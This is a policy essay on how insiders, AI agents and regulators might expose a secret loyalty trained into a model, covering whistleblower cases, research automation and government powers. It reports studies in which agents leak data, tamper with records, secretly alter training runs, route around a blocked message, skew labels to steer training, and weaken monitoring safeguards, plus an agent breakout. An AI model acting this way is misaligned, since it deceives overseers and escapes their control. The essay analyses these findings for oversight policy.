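The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared whistleblowing systems at seven AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* for summer 2025. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and had done so only after press reports about its restrictive exit agreements. The institute called on the other companies to publish theirs, with support from AIWI, which had contributed to the research. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, though staff may not trust it.

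Publishing a company's reporting procedure would at least let an employee, a lawyer or a regulator check who receives a report and what happens if it names the chief executive. Ganz and Koch think the main deterrent to reporting is the belief that nobody will act. They want the authorities that receive reports to publish how many they get, how long they take and how the cases end. Companies could publish the same figures for their own channels without revealing who reported or what about.

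### OpenAI in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that barred them from criticising the company. Anyone who did not sign within sixty days lost their units, a form of equity that could make up most of what they owned. The company could also exclude former staff from the annual sales, their only way to turn units into cash, so even people who had signed had reason to stay quiet.

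Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign. *OpenAI Exodus*, an account of that spring's departures, reports that the equity he gave up was worth 85% of his family's net worth. After reporters revealed the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested units and released most former staff from the promise.

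That summer, whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC alleging that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing certain information to federal authorities. In August Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman asking for records of changes to the agreements, employees' requests to make disclosures and any SEC investigation. He set a deadline of 15 August, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The complaint was specific, and the SEC could easily check it by reading the contracts.

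The "Right to Warn" letter of 4 June 2024 was much broader. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed it with two people from Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen stayed anonymous. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that the signatories asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks internally and in public without fear of retaliation. They addressed the public as well as the companies, and described no particular act of misconduct. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details.

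That criticism is accurate but a little unfair, because the letter was about the confidentiality rules that made details risky to share. An official who wanted to investigate OpenAI would have learned from it whom to interview, but not what to ask about. The letter mainly affected the debate about legislation.

In a third, more specific case from that year, OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov in April over alleged leaks. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the story for The Information, could not establish what the pair had leaked. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises the account Aschenbrenner later gave. He said he had written a memo about what he considered terrible security at the company, and that OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing it with the board after a serious incident. He said the company then dismissed him over a document that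 contained no confidential information, and told him he would have kept his job if he had not written the memo.

This is one side's account, and Mowshowitz treats it as serious only if it is true and complete. If it is, an employee took a specific warning to the company's top leadership, as most company policies recommend, and lost his job as a result.

### An anonymous account from Huawei

The closest public example of an insider describing secret training comes from China. In the summer of 2025, a group called HonestAGI published an analysis comparing the weights of Pangu Pro, a model Huawei had just released, with those of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. The correlation was 0.927. Correlations between similar models are usually below about 0.7, so the group suspected that Huawei had not trained its model from scratch.

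Someone claiming to work at Huawei then posted a long account on GitHub. According to AIWI, the writer alleged that one team had repeatedly presented other companies' models as its own and had deliberately trained on bad data to remove traces of the originals. Huawei acknowledged drawing on open-source work and called that common practice.

No outsider has confirmed the writer's identity, and copying a rival's model is much less serious than planting a loyalty in one. Still, the writer named a team, a method and specific models, so someone with access to Huawei's training records could have tested the account. The outside analysis and the inside account together were also stronger evidence than either alone. The same combination might reveal a secret loyalty if an employee knew which training run to look at and an inspector had the weights.

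### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic after four months as a researcher, warned on X that AI developers sincerely think AI may kill everyone this decade. He had left to say this publicly, and gave up his equity to do it (Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who confirmed that staff really believe AI could kill everyone.

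Coxon did not use an official channel for this warning and did not need one. He was describing a widely held belief about the technology, and his former colleagues' replies suggest that the belief was no secret inside the company. He did not accuse anyone at Anthropic of misusing a model.

The response in Washington was quick but produced little. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Some wanted a special session or a new committee on AI. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to pause advanced AI. But the House had only four days in session before the November election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong.

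New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of the big AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend only after her office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). When SpaceX's AI unit did not answer, the council subpoenaed it.

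One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of any fines AI companies pay because of their reports. If it passes, it will give AI staff in the city a financial incentive that state and federal AI laws lack. But a city's fines may be too small to make up for what an engineer at a leading developer could lose by speaking up, and few of those engineers work in New York.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

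*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter by twenty House Democrats about warnings from inside OpenAI. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers write that two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers add that the employees spoke up months before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, and that OpenAI left the warnings out when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August.

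These warnings were specific, and executives could have checked and fixed the lapse they described. The warnings stayed inside the company, and Congress seems to have learned of them from a newspaper after the harm had occurred.

OpenAI brought in METR, the outside evaluator, to investigate the breach. Tomek Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. All three had worked on safety for years, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI safety institute.

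OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a public statement on 9 October, it denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A fuller version of the statement refers to a "thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

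Later reports gave a more concrete reason, which was that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026)). It reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with a researcher at Redwood Research.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about security concerns over OpenAI's Astra model. Each of them describes the dismissal differently:

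- Korbak says the company told him, verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did.
- Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter describes him as careful to remove sensitive details from anything he shared.

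Korbak and colleagues' four-page letter of 8 October went to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI and was published online the same day. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that conduct that was normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. They also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to limit METR's access. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its commitment to safety (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

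The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages to an outsider would worry any company with valuable secrets, and OpenAI had further reason to worry about its staff that month, when police arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room, an allegation the engineer denies. But people who work with outside evaluators have to send them information, and a company's explanation for a dismissal is hard to check if it is given only verbally. OpenAI could help its case considerably by letting an independent person read the investigation file.

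None of the three has described going to a government body before the dismissals. This affects their legal position because American whistleblower laws generally do not treat METR as an official recipient of reports. People whose job is to find risks, such as safety researchers, face a further difficulty that Ganz and Koch call "duty speech". When they report a danger, their employer can argue that they were only doing their work and that whistleblower law does not apply.

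The main response from any public authority was the House Democrats' letter of 29 October, led by Representative Greg Casar. According to Constantin, the lawmakers asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked the company to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They gave it until 13 November to answer eleven sets of questions but, as members of the minority party, could not compel it to reply.

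Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the case is useful to an executive with something to hide. Most people who handle sensitive work have broken some rule about it, so a determined employer can usually find a real violation to cite. Given the phone checks, an employee who wants to contact a regulator would be wise to use a device that the company has no right to inspect and that has never been connected to its systems.

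### Warnings that an investigator could use

General warnings, such as Coxon's post and the Right to Warn letter, can persuade legislators that AI needs rules. But to expose a capture in progress, an insider would have to give an official something to check. The AI cases differ greatly in how much insiders gave officials to check.

| Disclosure | Who received it | What an official could have checked |
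|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | The press and the SEC | The wording of the contracts |
| Right to Warn letter, 2024 | AI companies and the public | Very little beyond the confidentiality rules |
| Aschenbrenner's security memo | OpenAI's board | The weaknesses he listed |
| The Huawei account, 2025 | The public, through GitHub | Training records and both sets of weights |
| Coxon's post, 2026 | The public, through X | Nothing about any person's conduct |
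| Warnings before the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI executives | Which tests ran without proper monitoring |
| The dismissed researchers' letter, 2026 | OpenAI's safety bodies and the public | The investigation file and the messages |

Only the complaint about exit agreements is known to have gone to a regulator, and it concerned contracts rather than models. The two most useful warnings about security, Aschenbrenner's and the ones before the Hugging Face breach, went to people inside OpenAI who already had the power to act. Coxon's post contained far less that anyone could investigate, yet dozens of politicians were talking about it within days.

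None of these people reported a capture, so the cases cannot show how often insiders would expose one. They suggest that AI staff are willing to take large personal risks, and that those with specific information tend to keep it inside the company for as long as they can. This is usually responsible, but it gives the chief executive more time when he or she is the suspect.

An insider who has seen one odd training run may also be unsure whether it is worth reporting. According to Ganz and Koch, AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders put a question anonymously to an independent expert without revealing confidential information. For a suspected secret loyalty, the expert could explain what an innocent version of the run would look like and which records would distinguish it from a malicious one. The insider could then tell a government office when the run took place, who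 ordered it and where the company keeps the data. The office would need its own technical staff to use this information.

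## What changes when AI systems replace the staff who could report

Most of the insiders in these cases learned what they knew by doing their jobs. If an AI agent does the job instead, there is one fewer possible witness. To train a secret loyalty into a model, someone has to prepare the examples, run the training and test the result. At a large developer, that work might involve dozens of people, any of whom could talk to a regulator. A chief executive who can give the work to AI needs only a few confidants and can choose them for their loyalty.

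### How much of the research AI already does

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

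Agents succeeded at 25% of the assignments to write code for running and serving models, but 79% of those to monitor training runs for problems. Automating this monitoring first would be worrying, because the people who do it are well placed to notice a training run that nobody can explain.

Colleagues may also see less of each other's work. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers brought experiments that had gone wrong. These sessions let researchers see each other's experiments, though they were never meant as inspections. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

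Staff who could report problems remain, however. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Its work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, partly because it hired more people. So far, automation has probably reduced staff's chances to notice problems more than it has reduced the number of staff. That could change, because the median OpenAI researcher, when asked hypothetically, was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the AI agents.

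### Counting the witnesses

Suppose that *n* people know about a plan and that each would report it with probability *q*, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| People who know | Chance of a report if *q* is 2% | Chance of a report if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |
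| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% |

The 2% is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for any small *q*. Shrinking a plot from 100 people to five changes the likely outcome from exposure to secrecy, even if the five are no more loyal than the rest. Each of the five would have to be about 33% likely to report to match the original 87%. They will probably be less likely to report than average, because the leader picked them. If *q* falls to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of them reports drops to about 2.5%.

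Better whistleblower programmes can recover part of the loss by raising *q*. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and suggests that programmes work better when they pay rewards, protect people from retaliation and let them report anonymously. But anonymity is hard to provide when only a handful of people know the secret, because the leader has so few suspects.

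### Why people stay silent together

The formula assumes that each person decides independently, which is rarely true inside a company. A dismissal can frighten a whole team, as the three researchers who left OpenAI in October said it had. Staff who joined because they admire the founder, or whose wealth depends on the same shares, have similar reasons to stay silent.

People also look to each other when deciding whether to object. On AXRP, Davidson describes a tactic from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Plotters gather the senior officers and announce that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. Each officer sees that nobody objects and concludes that the others support it. An executive could do much the same in a meeting about an odd training run.

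The chance of a report depends heavily on whether people in the same company tend to stay silent together. Suppose one company in ten is open enough that each person has a 20% chance of reporting, while nobody in the other nine would ever report. The average is still 2%, but the chance of at least one report is now only about 10% with 100 witnesses and 7% with five. Automation hardly matters in this example, because even a large staff would be too frightened to report in nine of the ten companies. Real companies presumably fall somewhere between this example and one in which each person decides independently.

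Secrecy reduces the number of people who know enough to be witnesses. A hundred employees may each handle a piece of a project while only five understand what it is for.

### What AI systems do when they find wrongdoing

If AI agents take over the staff's work, they will also see the evidence that staff would have seen. Forethought proposes that AI systems used for research refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. Developers could also have these systems log or report such requests.

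Researchers have tested whether models report wrongdoing unprompted, but the tests count different things. SnitchBench, a May 2025 test that the programmer Simon Willison reran, looks for attempts to contact government agencies or the press. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the WhistleBench dataset also counts messages to a company's own compliance team. A model could therefore score high on WhistleBench and low on SnitchBench.

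In 2025, Anthropic used its auditing tool Petri to test 14 models in 111 scenarios, The Decoder reports. In one set of scenarios, the models worked as agents inside fictional organisations, and several tried to report signs of misconduct to outsiders. Some also tried to report clearly harmless conduct, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean, so Anthropic suspected that they were following familiar story patterns more than weighing the harm.

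The most detailed results come from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which ran each model 20 times through several invented workplaces.

| Situation | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company overstates how safe its new model is, and its leaders dismiss the agent's concerns | The agent itself sends confidential information outside | 9 of 260 runs; the highest rate was 3 in 20, for Claude Opus 4.7 |
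| A founder hides a $35,000 payment to himself from investors | The agent alters or creates records in a way that could hide evidence | 119 of 260 runs; from none for two models to 20 in 20 for DeepSeek V4 |
| A team orders a training run to which the agent has objected | The agent secretly changes the run | 12 of 240 runs, 11 of them by Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Agents leaked in about 3% of the runs where a company misled the public, and they tampered with records in 46% of the runs where a founder asked for help. Many of the agents that did not leak complained internally, but in a case of capture the complaint might reach the person responsible. An executive attempting capture would find these results encouraging. However, the researchers searched for situations that produce bad behaviour, so the figures show what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it would.

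In one run that went further, Claude Opus 4.5, working as an assistant called Atlas, tried to email outside auditors after its employer had launched the model with the misleading claim. The company's systems blocked the message. Atlas then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior researcher and helped her word an innocent-looking question for a channel that other AI companies could read. Lynch and colleagues treat this as a failure, since Atlas steered a frightened employee into taking a serious risk after the company's leaders had told Atlas to stop. The run also shows that Atlas still needed a person, because the evidence would have stayed inside the company if AI had replaced the junior researcher too.

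AI systems may also be unreliable as record keepers. In another experiment, models had to label whether a second model had complied with instructions that it had in fact refused on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 86% of cases. When the consequence was reversed, it did so in 17%. A stricter definition of compliance cut the 86% to 7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. An investigator should therefore prefer the raw log to an AI's summary of it.

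### What developers tell their models

Developers mostly want their models to refuse illicit requests without reporting them. The version of OpenAI's Model Spec that Lynch and colleagues quote instructs models to decline such requests but not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and it gives whistleblowing as an example of such enforcement. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 with faithfulness to human intent as its foundation, which does not suggest that models will have more freedom to report unprompted.

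Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue in preference to taking drastic action. It should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Anthropic does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough and society has not prepared for such reports. Google had not published a comparable document for Gemini when Lynch and colleagues wrote.

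These rules are sensible for a model that serves millions of customers. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* quotes Anthropic's concern about privacy and about leaks from "confused attempts at whistleblowing". But when a model only refuses an executive's request, nobody else learns of it, and the executive can reword the request or try another model.

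### An official channel for AI reports

Slavkovik and colleagues propose letting AI systems report on the company that made them, under fixed rules. A report would normally go to internal compliance first, then to an independent auditor or a regulator if that failed or the matter was urgent. The scheme would protect a report only if the system had legitimate access to the information, alleged real wrongdoing and did not contradict reliable evidence. It would also replace the reporting system's identity with a pseudonym and log every attempt to look up that identity. Nobody has tested the scheme at a developer.

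The obvious objection to having AI agents report plots is that they would also make false accusations. The number of false accusations depends heavily on how many sessions the agents run and how often they make mistakes. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions, and 30 of them serve a plot. If the agents report half of those 30 and wrongly report one in 10,000 of the rest, officials get 15 true reports and about 100 false ones, and a small office could check them all. If the agents wrongly report one in 100, officials get the same 15 true reports and about 10,000 false ones.

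Someone could also fake evidence to get a rival investigated. The experiments show that this is possible, because all the evidence in them was fake and some models acted on it anyway. The scheme's check against reliable records would help, unless the forger could write to those records too. An insider might also try to persuade a model that genuine evidence is part of a test.

Confidentiality is easier to protect. The duty to report could apply only to agents that work on the developer's own models, so it would not cover customers' conversations. A report could also give only the time, the account and the training run concerned, and the content could stay at the company until an official asked for it.

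The hardest objection to relying on AI systems to report misconduct is that whoever trains the model can remove that behaviour. The same retraining would change every copy of the model, so a thousand copies are not a thousand independent checks. An executive can also test in private, as often as necessary, whether a model will report a request, which nobody can do with a colleague.

This objection can be partly answered. An honest model should refuse to help with the retraining, so the executive would have to involve people or use a version without safeguards. That is one more reason to require several approvals for access to such versions. Retraining also changes the fingerprint of the weights. Reporting need not depend on the model's willingness, because ordinary software could notify outsiders whenever someone opens a session without safeguards or starts an unapproved training run. That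 software would need protection from the agents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

Who receives the notice also matters. If it goes only to the company's lawyers, the chief executive may be able to suppress it. If it goes to a board committee, the external auditor and a government office at the same time, the executive would have to control all three to suppress it. For suspected capture, this seems better than starting with internal compliance.

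Slavkovik and colleagues expect companies to resist reporting systems, which cost money, reduce what a company can keep to itself and give hackers another way in. Developers are therefore unlikely to build them for this purpose unless a law or a government contract requires it.

### Keeping people in sensitive work

Governments could also require developers to keep a minimum number of human staff. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automation could leave dangerous decisions to a handful of people. They say policymakers may have to decide whether to require human involvement, but they do not recommend a number. They mainly propose that developers track how many researchers they employ, how senior those researchers are, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. A regulator with access to these records could see when a sensitive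 task was about to have no humans working on it.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons for optimism. AI agents leave far more detailed records than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. If honest people read those records, an automated department could be easier to inspect than a human one.

A headcount rule would have to account for who the people are and how well the law protects them. By the formula, five people who would each report with a probability of 10% are a better safeguard than 20 people at 2%. If the chief executive chooses them all, a minimum number provides little protection. A board committee or the safety team could appoint some of them, and the rule could require the company to tell the regulator when one leaves. They also need to understand the work. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who stop doing it themselves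 may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors, and somebody who approves hundreds of agent-written changes a day will notice very little.

Requiring people to do certain tasks would slow research, which developers in a close race will resent. A rule could limit the delay by covering only a few tasks, such as changing the data that shapes a model's character, granting access without safeguards and approving the final weights. It would also be easier to adopt while people still do these jobs, because later a developer would have to hire and train staff for work its agents had already taken over.

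## What governments can order a developer to do

A rule that keeps people in sensitive work needs an authority that can impose it and respond when a company breaks it. The most forceful response a government can give is a halting order, which requires the company to stop training, using or releasing a model. Governments can also demand records, seek fines or attach conditions to something the company wants.

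How useful a power is against internal capture depends on what triggers it, who decides to use it, whether it reaches internal deployment, and whether it binds individuals or only the company. Governments have already gained or tried several:

| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | Does it reach internal deployment? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | The European Commission | Disputed | The company |
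| State frontier AI laws | Mainly missing or false documents, unreported incidents and broken frameworks | The state's attorney general, then a court | Partly, through the company's own framework | The company |
| Conditions on OpenAI | A concern about safety or security | A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit | Possibly | The company and its directors |
| US review of new models | A plan to release a model with strong hacking skills | Federal officials, if the company takes part | No | Nobody, legally |
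| US export controls | Foreign access that threatens national security | The Commerce Department | Perhaps for foreign staff | Companies and individuals |

### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It does so through the AI Office, and the Act lays out a series of steps:

1. The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider.
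2. If these do not settle whether the provider complies, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt an investigation.
3. The Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may discuss remedies with the provider first and make any promises binding.
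4. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules, refuses access, gives misleading information or ignores a required measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose a contractor finds an executive's order to make a model steer government customers and sends a copy to the EU's AI Office. Officials could demand the training records and test the model, but they would need the weights and training data to have a good chance of finding a narrow loyalty. The EU AI Act mentions programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means", which seems broad enough to include weights, though a provider could dispute this. If the company lied in its answers, the Commission could fine it for lying without proving that the loyalty existed.

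Stopping the executive would be harder. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a disloyal model affects its availability on the European market, which would protect European agencies, but the executive could keep using it in San Francisco. The Commission could go further by instructing the company to reduce a serious risk, for example by closing the executive's account, but it might first have to win the dispute over whether the Act covers purely internal models. The fines apply to the provider, and the Commission cannot dismiss or ban an executive.

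### Fines under state law

In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. New York's law will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also provides for civil penalties against the company.

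In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped the ban and cut both maximum penalties by 90%.

If an executive bypasses an access rule in the company's own framework, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53, even if the model is only deployed internally. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the law counts as large. SB 53 does not authorise the Attorney General to close the executive's account or stop a training run. To get either result, the Attorney General would have to ask a judge for an injunction under another law, such as the state's ban on unfair business practices.

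### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained stronger terms from OpenAI without any new AI law. OpenAI began as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities to make sure they use their assets for their stated purposes. To turn its business into a more conventional company, OpenAI needed both officials not to object. In October 2025, they agreed not to object, on conditions.

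OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as returns for shareholders. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The main conditions that bear on capture are:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
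- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power to halt a release is unusually broad because it does not depend on a set number of deaths or dollars. The conditions do not mention halting a training run or an executive's private use of a model, but the committee could try to stop either by requiring the company to reduce a risk. The conditions also affect individuals, since the foundation can remove a director and the attorneys general can go to court if the people running a charity misuse it.

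The weakness of these requirements is that a committee inside the organisation makes the first decision. The committee has to learn about a problem before it can act, and most of its information comes from the company. Delaware required at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, so most of the foundation's directors could still sit on both boards. If the committee did nothing, an attorney general would have to discover this, gather evidence and sue.

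These terms also apply only to OpenAI. No attorney general has the same power over a developer that was never a charity. But the case shows that officials can obtain a lot when a company needs their consent, which is one of the better arguments for licensing.

### The federal review of new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It tells agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can let the government help choose those partners.

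The order also states that this part does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration could not have created one by order alone because, as Just Security points out, it would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

Ten days later the government showed that export controls could also keep a model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and banned foreigners from using either. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the apparent trigger was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it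 followed no formal test or agreed threshold. According to DW, officials eased the restrictions around the start of July.

The legal basis was doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export rules are a strained fit. Commerce might have listed model weights as a controlled item, but the Trump administration had itself withdrawn the rule that would have created the category. Still, export law has two features that most AI laws lack. It can treat giving technology to a foreign employee inside the United States as an export, so it might cover some internal use, and people who wilfully break it can go to prison. But it would not stop an American chief executive from using a model alone inside the company.

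### Customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when the government intervened against its rival. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. The Information reported that Altman told staff in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". On 26 June OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

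CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told the news site Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that the companies alone decided on timing and scope, and that any tests or meetings were voluntary.

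The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had watched Anthropic lose its main products two weeks earlier, so a request from the same department carried an obvious threat. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this argument from the left, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, also describes a licensing system that is voluntary only in name. OpenAI complied but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

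The approvals soon spread to other programmes. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a mid-July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in their restricted cybersecurity programmes. The White House again called participation voluntary.

The administration finished the framework for these reviews by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Some details leaked, including an exemption reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation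 framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In mid-October, the public still did not know which models the framework covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

A government can reasonably keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass the test. Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify, because a company that has not seen them cannot tell whether a refusal follows them, and a court would have little to compare the refusal with.

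The review would probably do little against internal capture. It measures whether a model is good at hacking, and a secretly loyal model could be bad at hacking or deliberately underperform. The review also starts only when a company plans a release, so the executive with a private account would never trigger it. Government testers with 30 days' access could look for a secret loyalty, but the order does not require them to.

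### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would replace these improvised powers with statutory ones. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act, first proposed in July. The July bill required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

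*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have experts evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Government evaluators who work inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
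| When approval or testing is necessary | Before internal or external deployment | Before release | The bill has no general licence |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes, set by the government | Yes, as part of licensing | No |
| What can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order | The regulator can withhold approval or block the model | The government can block a dangerous model |

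For internal capture, the most important difference between MONITOR and SAFE is when evaluators arrive. Under MONITOR, a developer needs approval to release a model, so a model that a chief executive keeps private would never come up for approval. SAFE would put officials inside the company to test a model before its staff start using it. Those officials could also notice an unauthorized account, although the SAFE draft is aimed mainly at dangerous models, not disloyal executives.

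SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as enough authority to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could use the same authority to keep people involved in sensitive tasks where they might witness a capture.

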